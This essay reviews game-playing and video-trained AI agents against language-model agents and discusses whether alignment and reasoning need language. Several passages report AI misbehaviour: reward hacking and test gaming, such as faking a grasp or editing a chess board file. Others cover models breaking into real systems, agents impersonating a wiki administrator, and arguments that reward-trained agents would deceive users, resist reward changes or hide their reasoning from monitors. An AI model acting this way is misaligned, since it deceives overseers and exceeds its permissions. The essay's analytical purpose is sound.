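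The largest model, Pan, has 4 billion weights. Alex said it trained on about 500,000 hours of Minecraft video, roughly seven times as much as VPT used after filtering. According to Pantograph, Pan can fight monsters, search for particular objects, cross difficult obstacle courses and build structures on request. Its goal pictures include a longer cobblestone wall, a wooden floor added to a house, and a harvested and replanted field. In some tasks the agent starts out holding the wrong tool, such as an axe when it has to lay a floor. Pantograph didn't train it on any of these goals specifically, whereas Dreamer 4 needed a reward for each task.

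When a forum user asked how Pan compared with scripted game characters, Alex called it "obviously a lot less consistent today" but capable of far more varied behaviour. Pan works only in Minecraft. The company expects larger versions to play other games and control robots, and it hopes that reinforcement learning on video will produce superhuman models in many areas at once. This is a long way from what the company has shown. Choosing the best next step at each point can combine the strengths of many players, but the estimates still come from watching people, so they will be poor in situations that people rarely encounter.

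NeuroAI Lab's *Robot Capabilities as Probabilistic Inference over Next Token Prediction* describes PsiBorg, a robot model that also takes a single frame as its goal. Before choosing its movements, PsiBorg predicts how long reaching the goal will take. Its developers found that this greatly improved the movements compared with using the goal frame alone. A supervisor can also use the prediction to spot problems, because if the expected time keeps rising while the robot works, something has gone wrong.

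### What a picture leaves out

Even a simple goal picture contains more than the person who chose it intended. A picture of a longer wall may also show a sunset and a sheep, and nothing in it marks the wall as the part that matters. *Open-World Multi-Task Control Through Goal-Aware Representation Learning and Adaptive Horizon* (Cai, 2023) found this to be a particular problem in Minecraft, where scenes from different tasks look much more alike than in a standard set of robot tasks. The player also sees only part of the surroundings at any moment, so a picture of one side of the wall can't show whether the far side is finished.

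An agent can also match a goal picture without achieving what the picture shows. In a 2017 experiment at OpenAI, people watched short clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the ones in which it did better at grasping a ball. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. An agent that tries to make its view match a picture could cheat in a similar way whenever faking the view is easier than producing the real result.

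A goal picture shows a single moment, so even with better cameras it can't distinguish between two courses of events that end in the same view. This means it can't express most prohibitions. For example, someone may want the agent to build a wall without taking stone from the villagers' houses, but a picture of the finished wall looks the same either way. Adding a picture of a house still standing would protect only that house.

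Conditions are equally hard to show in a picture. "Cover the hay if it rains" calls for one result in wet weather and another in dry weather, and a picture can show only one of them. If the goal is to keep at least ten loaves in the chest all winter, a picture of ten loaves in March would also fit an agent that let the chest run empty in January. Pictures don't show consent either. A neighbour's horse looks the same in the stable whether the neighbour lent it or the agent stole it.

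Developers can express many of these goals in a code without words. A reward function can subtract points for each stone taken from a house, but the agent will still take a stone whenever doing so earns more points than it loses. To avoid that, the developer can set a strict limit by asking for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected number of stolen stones is zero. Engineers also write conditions in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. The rule for the hay could be "always (rain → covered within 60 seconds)", which a program can check against a log of the weather and the state of the hay. Developers can also reward staying alive, another goal that no single picture captures. *From diamond mining to open world survival* reports promising results from tuning a Minecraft agent to survive.

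Consent is harder because it is difficult to find out whether someone has given it. A code could include a 1 or a 0 for whether the owner agreed, but something has to set the number. A button would be enough for a lift door. For a medical operation or a loan, consent depends on what the person understood, whether anyone pressured them, and whether they have since changed their mind, which people find out mostly by talking. An agent could follow a consent rule without having learned from text, but somebody or something that understands language would have to tell it when the rule applied.

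A goal stated in words also leaves things out, but a short phrase can set a very long task. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four language-model agents a single goal, to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. Nobody assigned them roles or gave them a plan. They divided the work through the game's chat, wrote 2,783 programs to control their characters, died 605 times and killed the dragon after about 27 hours. A picture of a dying dragon would have expressed the same outcome. The phrase was enough because the agents knew a great deal about the game, presumably from text Gemini had learned from. An agent without that knowledge would have done no better with the phrase than with the picture.

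### LaCroix's case that alignment needs language

Alignment means getting an AI's aims to match those of the people it serves. Travis LaCroix, a philosopher at Durham University, argues in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2024) that linguistic communication is necessary but not sufficient for robust alignment.

The argument borrows from economics, where a principal-agent problem arises when one party (the principal) asks another (the agent) to act on its behalf. A shop's owner, for example, can't see how hard the manager works. In standard economic models, a principal who knew everything the agent knew and did could write a contract that made the agent behave exactly as the principal wished, even if the agent wanted something else. LaCroix concludes that missing information causes the problem more than conflicting aims do. Missing information can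 cause trouble even when there is no conflict. If I pick a number and we both win a prize when you guess it, our interests match, but you will probably guess wrong unless I can tell you the number.

If alignment is a problem of this kind, solving it requires a way to pass on information, and more complicated cases require a richer one. LaCroix argues that language is uniquely rich because people can combine a limited stock of words into an unlimited number of exact messages. LaCroix also argues that AI developers moved from hand-written rules to learning because the rules were too rigid for the real world, yet they still fix the objective by hand. People's values change, and LaCroix thinks only language lets an agent keep up with those changes.

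One reply is that an agent could work out what people value by watching them. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by looking for the reward function that best explains someone's behaviour. LaCroix answers that many reward functions explain the same behaviour, that people often fail to act on their values, and that asking someone is much faster. These are good reasons to want language, but language could be the best channel available without being necessary. For a robot that stacks boxes, pictures and a stop button may be enough. LaCroix would agree about simple cases, so the disagreement is about how complicated a case must be before language is necessary.

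LaCroix's claim also depends on how language is defined. An earlier draft, *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2022), allowed the signals to be "verbal or nonverbal" and treated the ability to build complex meanings from simpler parts as the defining feature. Temporal logic has that feature, so a code that can express any prohibition or condition might count as a language by this standard, even if nobody could speak it. The claim would then be harder to refute with counterexamples, but it would no longer imply that agents have to learn English or Chinese, let alone start from text.

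The step about contracts is the weakest when applied to an AI capable of takeover. A contract controls the manager because the owner can withhold wages or go to court. An AI that could overpower everyone would have no reason to honour a contract, however much people knew about its aims. Full information would help people stop it before it became that powerful, but wouldn't make conflicting aims harmless.

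LaCroix doesn't expect language models to help, arguing that their output is literally meaningless and that people read the meaning into it. But LaCroix also holds that a merely functional grasp of language would be enough to solve some alignment problems. The agents in the Minecraft team had at least a functional grasp, since they took an instruction, told each other what they had learned and acted on the messages for more than a day.

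If LaCroix is right, an agent without language would be harder to align, but that is no reason to think it would be less able to take power.

### Whether agents built on language models are easier to align

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) for agents that store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences and use a language model to decide what to do next. A developer can write the goal down instead of finding a reward function to stand in for it, and the agent doesn't have to infer its goal from its training. Anyone can also open the file and read the plan.

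Transformer reports a different argument from Marblestone, the former DeepMind scientist. Marblestone says a model that learns to predict a huge sample of human writing also picks up an approximation of human values that is "fairly close to something you can tweak to be honest and helpful and harmless". An agent that learns only from reward starts without that approximation. Marblestone thinks the industry may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising language models first.

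This argument favours learning from people, and writing is only one way to do that. VPT and Pan also learned from human behaviour, so they should have picked up some human habits. But recordings of play show much less than writing does about what people think is right. A library contains many explanations of why robbing people is wrong, while Minecraft players raid villages, and a model that copies them will too. On this argument, video-trained agents would fall somewhere between language models and agents such as AlphaZero.

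Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, has criticised the reward-only approach most directly. Silver and Sutton had proposed adjusting an agent's reward whenever its user is dissatisfied. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes argued that a capable agent would then learn to make the user appear satisfied, by deceit or pressure if those worked. He added that punishing the agent for lying would teach it to avoid getting caught, and that it would have a reason to stop anyone from changing its reward. Byrnes believes that a reward system in the brain makes people care about one another, so he thinks some reward system can produce kindness, but nobody yet knows how to write it down.

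Byrnes's objection is hard to answer for an agent that might outwit its user. It is less serious for weaker agents, whose tricks people can spot and correct, as they did with the boat. It also applies to language models, because developers now train them with a lot of reinforcement learning. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument has weakened as the training has changed, because the agents they described in 2023 relied much more on prediction.

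*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told language models to win a chess game against Stockfish, a program they had no hope of beating fairly. OpenAI's o3 model interfered with the game's software in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried something similar in 36% of its runs. The instruction was in plain English, and almost any person would have taken "win" to mean winning by the rules, so a goal stated in words can fail in the same way as the score did in the boat race.

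More serious cases followed in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages about their tasks. Some posed as the site's administrator, using a username in which one letter was a nearly identical Cyrillic one.

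These incidents show that learning from text doesn't make an agent safe. But companies have given language models far more freedom on real networks than they have given agents like Pan, so the incidents don't show that learning from text makes an agent less safe than the alternatives. Testing Marblestone's comparative claim properly would require two agents of similar ability with the same access, one of which had never learned from human writing, and no such pair exists.

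### Looking for the goal inside the network

An agent trained with a correct reward may still learn the wrong goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a game in which the player runs through obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ran past it to the right-hand end. They could not have told from the agent's excellent training score whether it was pursuing the coin or the end of the level.

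One way to check is to look for the goal in the network's internal activity. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes training linear probes, which are simple formulas, to predict from that activity which achievement a game-playing agent would complete next, which item it would gather or craft, and which square it would interact with. If a probe succeeds, the network may represent that goal somewhere, and changing the activity there should change what the agent does. In 2023, Alex Turner and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to guide a mouse through mazes to cheese. They found a few parts of the network that tracked the cheese, and they could often send the mouse somewhere else by editing those parts.

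This method can be used on agents that don't produce words. But a probe detects only what researchers thought to look for, and an agent might want many more things in the real world than the few items in a game.

Agents such as Pan and AlphaZero produce no written reasoning. Language models usually write out their reasoning, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the strongest ones increasingly solve hard problems without doing so. It also reported that these models are better at controlling, when asked, what their written reasoning reveals.

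## How these agents compare with language-model agents

Researchers have rarely tested both kinds of agent on the same task, and nearly all of the shared tasks are games. Agents built on language models now win most of them, often by a wide margin. But most of these tests help language models by giving instructions in words, and many also help them by pausing the game while the agent thinks.

### Games with instructions

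DeepMind has built general game-playing agents both with and without a language model at their core. The first SIMA agent, from March 2024, followed typed instructions in several commercial 3D games, using the picture on the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. Its core network had not started as a language model. It completed about 31% of the more complex tasks, compared with 71% for human players. In November 2025, DeepMind introduced SIMA 2, which has Gemini at its core. It roughly doubled the first agent's rate, which puts it close to human players. The whole gain can't be attributed to Gemini, because DeepMind also changed the training and had 20 more months to work on the agent.

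*From Game Generation to Game Playing* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) makes a wider comparison. Liu, Wu and colleagues built an agent called Script2Play, which chooses its actions every 200 milliseconds, and compared its scores with those of many other agents on two tests. The first, OpenHA, consists of Minecraft tasks such as mining a particular block, crafting an item or killing a monster. The second uses five 3D games from the OmniGameArena collection. These games pause while the agent decides, and their scores range from 0 to 1.

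| Agent | What its core network first learned from | Minecraft tasks completed | Average score in the five paused games |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | Minecraft video | 3.5% | not given |
| STEVE-1 | Minecraft video | 5.0% | not given |
| NitroGen | Video of many games | not given | 0.064 |
| Pixels2Play | Logged play of many games | not given | 0.037 |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion weights | Text and images | not given | 0.050 |
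| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Text and images | not given | 0.473 |
| Game-TARS, larger version | Text and images | 64.5% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Text and images | 82.7% | not given |
| Script2Play | Text and images | 69.6% | 0.640 |

The agents that learned from video or logged play did very badly, partly because of how the tests work. Nobody can ask VPT for a particular item, so its 3.5% mostly counts the times it happened to do what the test required. But STEVE-1, a version of VPT tuned to follow short text instructions, scored only 5.0%, so the lack of instructions isn't the whole explanation.

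NitroGen has the same disadvantage as VPT, because it takes in no language and Liu and colleagues deliberately chose games that require following instructions. Random play averaged 0.032 in the three of the five games for which they report it. In those three games, NitroGen averaged 0.060 and Pixels2Play 0.029, so neither was really playing them, even though Pixels2Play can follow simple instructions.

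A language-trained core was not enough for a high score either. The Qwen model with 122 billion weights scored lower than NitroGen, and a version three times as large reached only 0.106. Script2Play started from a Qwen model with 4 billion weights and scored 0.640 after training on 150 hours of play. Language pretraining seems to help in these games when the model is then trained to act, or when it is as strong as Gemini.

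ByteDance combined the two on a much larger scale. *Game-TARS* (2025) describes a vision-language model trained further on more than 20,000 hours of gameplay, along with other computer use. The agent acts every 50 to 100 milliseconds, too fast to write out its reasoning before each action, so it reasons in words only at important moments. To collect examples of such reasoning, ByteDance asked people to say their thoughts aloud at least three times a minute as they played, then used a language model to tidy the transcripts.

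In these recordings, more than 90% of actions repeated the one before, which can lead to the same causal confusion that Pixels2Play had. ByteDance halved the training weight of each successive repeat, so that the moments when the player changed action counted most. In October 2025 it reported that its agent had about twice the success rate of the previous best agent on open-world Minecraft tasks. In 3D web games that the agent had never seen, it performed close to the level of people who were also new to them.

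In Doom, a shooting game from 1993, the small, fast agent Script2Play does better than a general-purpose model on some tasks and worse on others. Liu and colleagues report average scores across four maps of 14.5 for Game-TARS, 12.9 for Script2Play and 11.3 for GPT-5, the best of the 2025 general-purpose models they list. Script2Play scored more than twice as much as GPT-5 on a map where the player holds a line against approaching enemies, but less than half as much on one of the two maps where the player also has to search for health and ammunition. Liu and colleagues explain that Script2Play sees only the current frame, so it can't remember where it has already looked.

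### Games that wait for the agent

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished Portal, a puzzle game in which the player crosses rooms by placing linked doorways on the walls. An enthusiast known as CozyBlaze ran the experiment and published the settings and logs. Rocky (2026) reports in *Incredible! A foreign developer had GPT-6 Astra play Portal on its own* that the run took 23 hours and 43 minutes and 3,336 calls to the software that controlled the game. That is an average of one call every 25.6 seconds.

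In each call, Astra could write a plan of up to 1,000 steps, enough for about 99 seconds of play. The software then unpaused the game, carried out the plan, paused again and sent back a new picture. With the pauses cut out, the video lasts about two hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. That is about two seconds of play per call, and nearly 11 hours of waiting for every hour of play. Some of the waiting came from an interruption in OpenAI's service, and CozyBlaze had chosen the setting that makes Astra reason for longest.

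The software also helped Astra by giving it the character's exact position and camera direction, which a human player doesn't get. Astra had no web search, hints or walkthrough, but Portal came out in 2007, so its training text presumably included guides to the puzzles. CozyBlaze cautioned against treating the run as a benchmark. The run is still good evidence that a language model can navigate a long 3D game and work out what to do, as long as the game pauses while the model decides on its next action.

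Pixels2Play chooses 20 actions a second on a home computer, so it would choose 512 in the time Astra took for an average call. But nobody has shown it finishing a game like Portal. Yue and colleagues had it play DOOM and Quake for their human judges from set checkpoints, for a minute or two at a time.

In a well-known negative result from 2025, no vision-language model could finish the first level of Quake, a 1996 shooting game. Most of these models also did badly at simple practice games that tested skills like moving a mouse and finding a route. As late as January 2026, Yue and colleagues wrote that vision-language models couldn't play games at a high level. The Portal run suggests that claim is now out of date for games that pause. It doesn't settle whether a language model could finish Quake at normal speed, because the monsters would have about 25 seconds to attack between plans.

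A turn-based game doesn't penalize a player for waiting. In a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzles, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### Computer work and long tasks

Computer use would be a fairer comparison, because most programs wait for the user, but nobody has published scores for both kinds of agent on the same test. Developers of language models usually report results on OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop software. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on the second version and took roughly 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes. Standard Intelligence has compared FDM-1 only with other versions of FDM-1.

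A 40-minute task would fit easily in FDM-1's memory, but it would take 72,000 steps at FDM-1's frame rate, so even rare mistakes could spoil it. Astra makes far fewer decisions in the same period and can stop to check its work.

The standard measure for longer tasks is the time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR reported on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that time horizons on its tasks, which are largely software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had time horizons of about an hour in March 2025. By the time of the report, they had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

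There is no comparable figure for an agent built without a language model, but the Minecraft results allow a very rough estimate. Dreamer 4 and VPT, even after reinforcement learning, found diamonds in well under half of their attempts. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to find one, so both agents have a time horizon of less than 20 minutes in Minecraft.

But the measure depends heavily on the kind of task. A serious game of chess takes people several hours, and AlphaZero would win nearly every game against them, so by the same reasoning it had a horizon of several hours in 2017. METR's figure is more reason to worry about takeover because its tasks, unlike chess, resemble work that an AI would have to do to gain power.

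### Why text has taught more than video

Unlike language models, which learned to solve problems, video models mostly learned to make videos. Many researchers had expected video models to learn more, because predicting the next frame of a video is much like predicting the next word of a text, and video shows far more of the physical world. Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to explain the difference in his essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025).

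Levine answers that text records the products of human thought. Suppose a page contains the line "17 × 24 = 408". To fill in the last number for problems it has never seen, a network has to do something equivalent to multiplying. A video of someone working out the same problem in their head shows a person sitting still, so a network can predict the next frame almost perfectly without multiplying. The title refers to Plato's story of prisoners who see only the shadows of objects on a cave wall. For a language model, the shadows are what people have written, and by learning to predict them it reconstructs some of the thinking behind them.

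Levine doesn't conclude that text is enough. People acquired their skills by learning from experience, while a language model copies those skills without first being able to learn that way. Levine expects AI to lack human adaptability until it can learn from experience as people do. Sutton holds a similar view.

LeCun also thinks predicting pixels teaches too little, but he would still train the network on video and have it predict abstract summaries of the video instead. That could teach the network how a cup falls, but it's less clear how it would teach multiplication, because a summary of a person sitting still contains no arithmetic either.

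Recordings of computer screens are a partial exception to Levine's argument. A recording of a programmer at work captures more of the person's thinking than the finished file does, because it shows the code appearing line by line, along with the mistakes and corrections that the file leaves out. But most of what the recording shows is text, so a model such as FDM-1 that learns from these recordings still learns from writing, though less directly.

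Text may also be ahead because companies have spent much more on training language models than video models, and because most video comes without a record of the actions people took. Language models can be the worse starting point for agents that do physical tasks. In Minecraft, a model trained to predict video of the game was a better starting point for an agent than Google's Gemma 3, although Gemma had not been trained on that video.

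### LeCun's byte count

LeCun often defends learning from video by counting bytes. In a version from early 2024, he took a language model trained on 10¹³ tokens of about two bytes each, which makes 2 × 10¹³ bytes. Reading that much text would take a person well over 100,000 years. A four-year-old child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. The child's two optic nerves have about two million fibres between them, and LeCun assumed that each carries 10 bytes a second:

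57.6 million seconds × 2 million fibres × 10 bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

On this count, the child's eyes alone have taken in more than 50 times as much data as the language model. In a later version, LeCun assumed one byte per second for each nerve fibre, which cut the child's total to 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes. He also used a larger text corpus of 3 × 10¹³ tokens at three bytes each, or 9 × 10¹³ bytes. These changes reduced the ratio from 58 to about 1.3, mostly because of the lower rate assumed for each fibre.

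Even with exact figures, bytes would be a poor measure of what anyone can learn. A child who stared at a blank wall for four years would receive as many bytes by this method as one who explored the world, because the method multiplies time by the capacity of the nerve, regardless of what the nerve carries. Compressing the data first would remove the repetition, but it would give too much weight to noise. An hour of television static, which contains nothing to learn, would count for more than an hour of any film because static hardly compresses at all.

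The total also depends on where in the eye one counts. Each retina has more than 100 million light-sensitive cells but only about a million fibres leading out of it, so counting at the cells would make the total roughly 100 times larger without the child knowing anything more. Children who are blind from birth receive none of these bytes, yet they learn to talk and reason. They do get plenty of information from touch and hearing, as LeCun could answer, but that means the number of bytes reaching the eye doesn't explain much about how children become intelligent.

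A more useful measure is how much a body of data improves an agent at a particular task. Hafner and colleagues used this measure in their comparison with Gemma 3. Nobody has run a similar comparison for tasks such as research or planning, where Levine's argument suggests text would help most.

LeCun's underlying point holds despite the bad arithmetic, because young children learn a great deal before they can read. But they also hear a lot of speech in those years, which makes them a weaker example of learning without language.

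### Language models as teachers

The two kinds of agent are becoming harder to compare because language models now help to train agents that play games. A vision-language model generated Pixels2Play's instructions from the recordings. Script2Play goes further by using computer programs for its games, its teachers and the grading of its lessons.

Liu and colleagues began with short descriptions of skills, such as shooting at moving targets or jumping across gaps. Claude Opus 5.5 used each description to write a small game for the platform Roblox, a program to check whether the player had succeeded, and a "scripted teacher" program to play the game. The teacher read the positions of targets and enemies directly from the game's memory, so it didn't need the screen image. It used the same keys and mouse as the student model, Script2Play, and acted at the same speed. Script2Play then learned by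 behaviour cloning from the teacher's successful attempts, with only the screen and the instruction as input. The researchers supplied the descriptions and artwork and spot-checked the results, but nobody recorded any human play.

Automatic checks removed games that taught the wrong lesson. The teacher had to win at least 95% of its test games, while a player that stood still, held down the forward key or pressed keys at random had to fail almost every time. The games also came in pairs that had the same scene but different instructions, such as shooting all the red targets or all the blue ones, so a player that ignored the instruction would fail one of them. Recordings of people seldom contain such pairs, which is one reason agents trained to imitate those recordings are hard to steer.

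To compare the teachers with people, the researchers trained two copies of the same small Qwen model on about 8.7 hours of Minecraft each, one from scripted teachers and one from human play that OpenAI's contractors had recorded for VPT. On tasks that neither had practised, the copy trained on scripted play succeeded 53.3% of the time and the copy trained on human play 35.1%. A third copy, trained on 40 hours of human play, reached only 40.6%, but it did better than the script-trained copy at crafting and other menu tasks. The comparison somewhat favoured the scripted recordings, because each showed a whole task that began with its instruction, while the human recordings were clips of less than five seconds, matched to instructions afterwards.

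The skills did not transfer far beyond the lessons. An agent trained without any shooting games scored zero in OmniGameArena's shooting game. Some lessons also interfered with one another. An agent trained only on dodging scored 0.744 in a survival game, but adding lessons in running and jumping cut this to 0.427, because the agent kept moving forward and fell off. A language model can write games to teach a missing skill, but someone first has to notice that the skill is missing.

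Script2Play started from a language model, and Liu and colleagues didn't test whether a network without one could learn equally well from these lessons. The method doesn't rule this out, because the recordings consist of frames and key presses, and a picture of the goal could replace the typed instruction in many of the games. The resulting agent would never have learned from text, but a language model would have designed its training.

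Slowness also limits language models less when they can write programs like the scripted teachers. Astra needed about 25 seconds to plan each move in Portal, but a language model can spend hours writing a program that reacts five times a second. The Gemini agents that killed the Ender Dragon controlled their characters through programs like this.

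## Whether reasoning needs language

Agents built on language models lead on most shared tests, but this doesn't show that reasoning needs language. They may lead because, as Levine argues, text records so much human reasoning, or because companies have spent more on them. The claim that reasoning needs language can also mean three different things.

The strongest version of the claim that reasoning needs language is that people think in a natural language such as English, so anyone who lost their words would lose the ability to think. Another version is that thinking requires a symbolic code, a set of separate parts that combine according to rules. English, algebra and chess notation are all such codes, and a brain or an AI might use one that nobody speaks. Learning a language might also give a mind concepts it would otherwise lack, such as exact large numbers, even if it can later use them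 without words.

If people think in words, an AI without language might never reason well about anything complicated. If language mainly supplies concepts, such an AI could reason, but it would have to rediscover ideas that people took thousands of years to develop.

### People who have lost their words

The best evidence that thinking doesn't require words comes from brain scans and from people with brain damage. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews both. In the scanning studies, researchers first find a volunteer's language areas by comparing brain activity during reading with activity during a similar-looking task, such as reading made-up words. These areas respond to speech, writing and signing. The volunteer then does tasks that involve thinking but no sentences. Other parts of the brain handle arithmetic,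 logic problems, tests of working memory and thinking about what someone else believes, while the language areas stay almost inactive. The same is true when programmers read computer code.

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, often from a stroke. Some people with severe aphasia have lost both vocabulary and grammar but can still solve mathematical problems, find their way around, follow instructions given without words, and work out what another person believes. Some can also do formal logic and reason about causes. Researchers checked that the people they tested had lost language itself, not just the ability to speak or hear.

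Other patients do worse. *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2026) cites people with aphasia who scored poorly on reasoning tests that use no words, or who had trouble seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. But the language areas lie close to areas that support reasoning, so a stroke can damage both. Because a patient who fails a test may have lost two separate abilities, failures are harder to interpret than passes, which show that the ability can survive without language.

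The scans are easier to dispute. Drijvers, Small and Skipper argue that language is spread widely across the brain, and that averaging the scans hides much of it. *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, a 2025 study of people who grew up signing, argues that some tests count as "non-verbal" only because the questions contain no words. For example, someone putting pictures in order to make a story may be telling themselves the story in words. These objections weaken the evidence from scans, but they don't explain how patients with almost no language pass the tests. Watumull replies in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool* that language creates thoughts and that people use it mainly to communicate with themselves, but this argument rests on linguistic theory and aesthetics, not on evidence from patients.

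The patients had used language for decades before losing it, so they show that an adult can go on reasoning without words, but not that anyone could have learned to reason without them. Deaf children whose parents don't sign are a closer test of that, since some of them have little or no language for years. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, such children can still learn mathematics and work out chains of cause and effect, although some kinds of reasoning develop late.

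### A code that isn't English

People with aphasia might still think in a symbolic code. *The best game in town* (Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, 2022) defends the language-of-thought hypothesis, which holds that thinking uses such a code. In this code, the symbol for "dog" is the same in "the dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog", although its role changes. The paper lists six features of such codes and suggests that they tend to occur together, even in creatures without language.

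In *Do nonlinguistic creatures deploy mental symbols for logical connectives in reasoning?*, Carey (2023) doubts that they do. A 2016 experiment by Carey and Shilpa Mody shows why the question is hard to settle. They hid one sticker in cup A or B and another in cup C or D, then showed the child that A was empty. A child who reasons "A or B, not A, therefore B" should choose B, because C and D each have only a 50% chance of holding a sticker. Three-year-olds tended to choose B, but children of two and a half did not. The younger children might lack a mental symbol for "or", or they might find four cups too much to keep track of.

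Adults may not think in such a code either. Lupyan (2023) argues in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?* that the language-of-thought hypothesis predicts tidier thinking than people show. Fedorenko and colleagues leave the question open.

### Exact numbers and false beliefs

Numbers are a good test of whether language supplies concepts, because some languages have very few number words. Pirahã, spoken in the Brazilian Amazon, has three words for quantity, meaning roughly one, roughly two, and many. In 2004, Peter Gordon asked Pirahã speakers to match sets of objects and concluded that they didn't represent exact quantities above three. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* reports that later researchers found Pirahã speakers could succeed on several matching tasks, but had trouble when the sets were larger or when they had to remember the quantity.

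Comparing people within one Bolivian group, the Tsimane', removes some of the differences between cultures. In *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues (2026) report that some Tsimane' adults can count only to about 20, while others can count to 40 or more. On the harder matching tasks, people who could count to about 20 began to estimate when a set had more items than they could count. Practice could explain part of this, since people who work with exact quantities more often may also learn more number words.

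People seem able to keep track of a number without using words. Australian children who spoke Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa, which lack words for high exact numbers, did as well on exact-number tasks as English-speaking children in Melbourne. The Warlpiri and Anindilyakwa speakers used spatial strategies, while the Melbourne children mostly relied on language. Da Silva Sinha and colleagues tested 12 speakers of Awetý, a Brazilian language with exactly twenty number words, who did about as well as Portuguese speakers on tasks without words. Since the tasks stopped at 20, they don't show how Awetý speakers handle numbers they have no words for.

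Beliefs are harder to picture than quantities. In a typical false-belief test, someone puts a ball in a box and leaves the room, and another person moves the ball. To predict where the first person will look, the test-taker has to understand that this person believes something untrue. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a new sign language when a special education centre brought them together around 1980. In 2009, Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported that the first group of signers, by then adults, did worse on false-belief tests than younger people who had learned a richer version of the language. When the older signers were tested again two years later, they had learned more signs for mental states and their scores had improved.

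Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, studied four Nicaraguan homesigners, deaf adults who had never learned a shared language and communicated with gestures developed at home. The homesigners could tell what another person saw and how an object looked to that person. They could also remember that a photograph showed an earlier scene and no longer matched the present one. These tasks involve another person's viewpoint and an out-of-date record, both of which are part of a false belief. They still did badly on the false-belief tests, despite having watched people all their lives.

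Lack of schooling is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because hearing Spanish speakers with almost no schooling did better, though not all of them passed. But four people is a very small sample, and the homesigners had also missed thousands of conversations in which people explain what they think and why. They may have lacked information about minds more than a language for thinking about them. Other studies of deaf people have had mixed results. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes research in which deaf children's vocabulary and grammar predicted their success even on tests that used very few words. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes a study of deaf young adults in which signing ability did not predict success, though its testing methods had problems.

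Adults with aphasia can usually still understand that other people hold false beliefs. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten conclude that language may help people develop this ability without being necessary for using it afterwards. This fits the evidence from the patients and the signers, and suggests that an AI could reason without words more easily than it could acquire all the relevant concepts without them.

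### Video models and puzzles

Lupyan and colleagues predict that an AI trained without language would match animals but struggle with analogies, understanding other people's minds, and learning a wide range of skills. Models that generate video are a partial test of this prediction. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave the company's Veo 3 a picture and a typed instruction, such as to slide a red circle through a maze to a green one. The model had not been trained specifically for these tasks and responded to each with an eight-second video.

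Veo 3 solved 78% of five-by-five mazes within ten tries, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. Allowing ten tries raises the score a lot, since a model with only a 14% chance of solving a maze on each try would also reach 78%. On visual analogies, where the model has to apply the change between two pictures to a third, Veo 3 usually handled changes of colour and size but did worse than guessing on reflections and rotations.

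Veo is not language-free, because it learned to follow typed instructions and the service that runs it uses a language model to rewrite them. Wiedemer and colleagues think that language model probably solved some of the tasks, including a Sudoku. To check whether it had also solved the mazes, they gave them to a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It couldn't reliably solve them from the picture, so the video model probably solved them itself.

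Later tests of video models have found clear limits. In *VGI-Bench*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on short visual tasks such as untying a knot. They calculated scores by multiplying how much of the task a model completed by how well it followed the rules. The best model, Seedance 2.0, scored 51.0 out of 100. The models rarely corrected a mistake, because the later stages of generating a video mostly sharpen what the early stages produced. Some failures look like cheating. *Video Models Reason Early* (2026) reports that the model HunyuanVideo often moved the goal or entered forbidden squares, even in small mazes.

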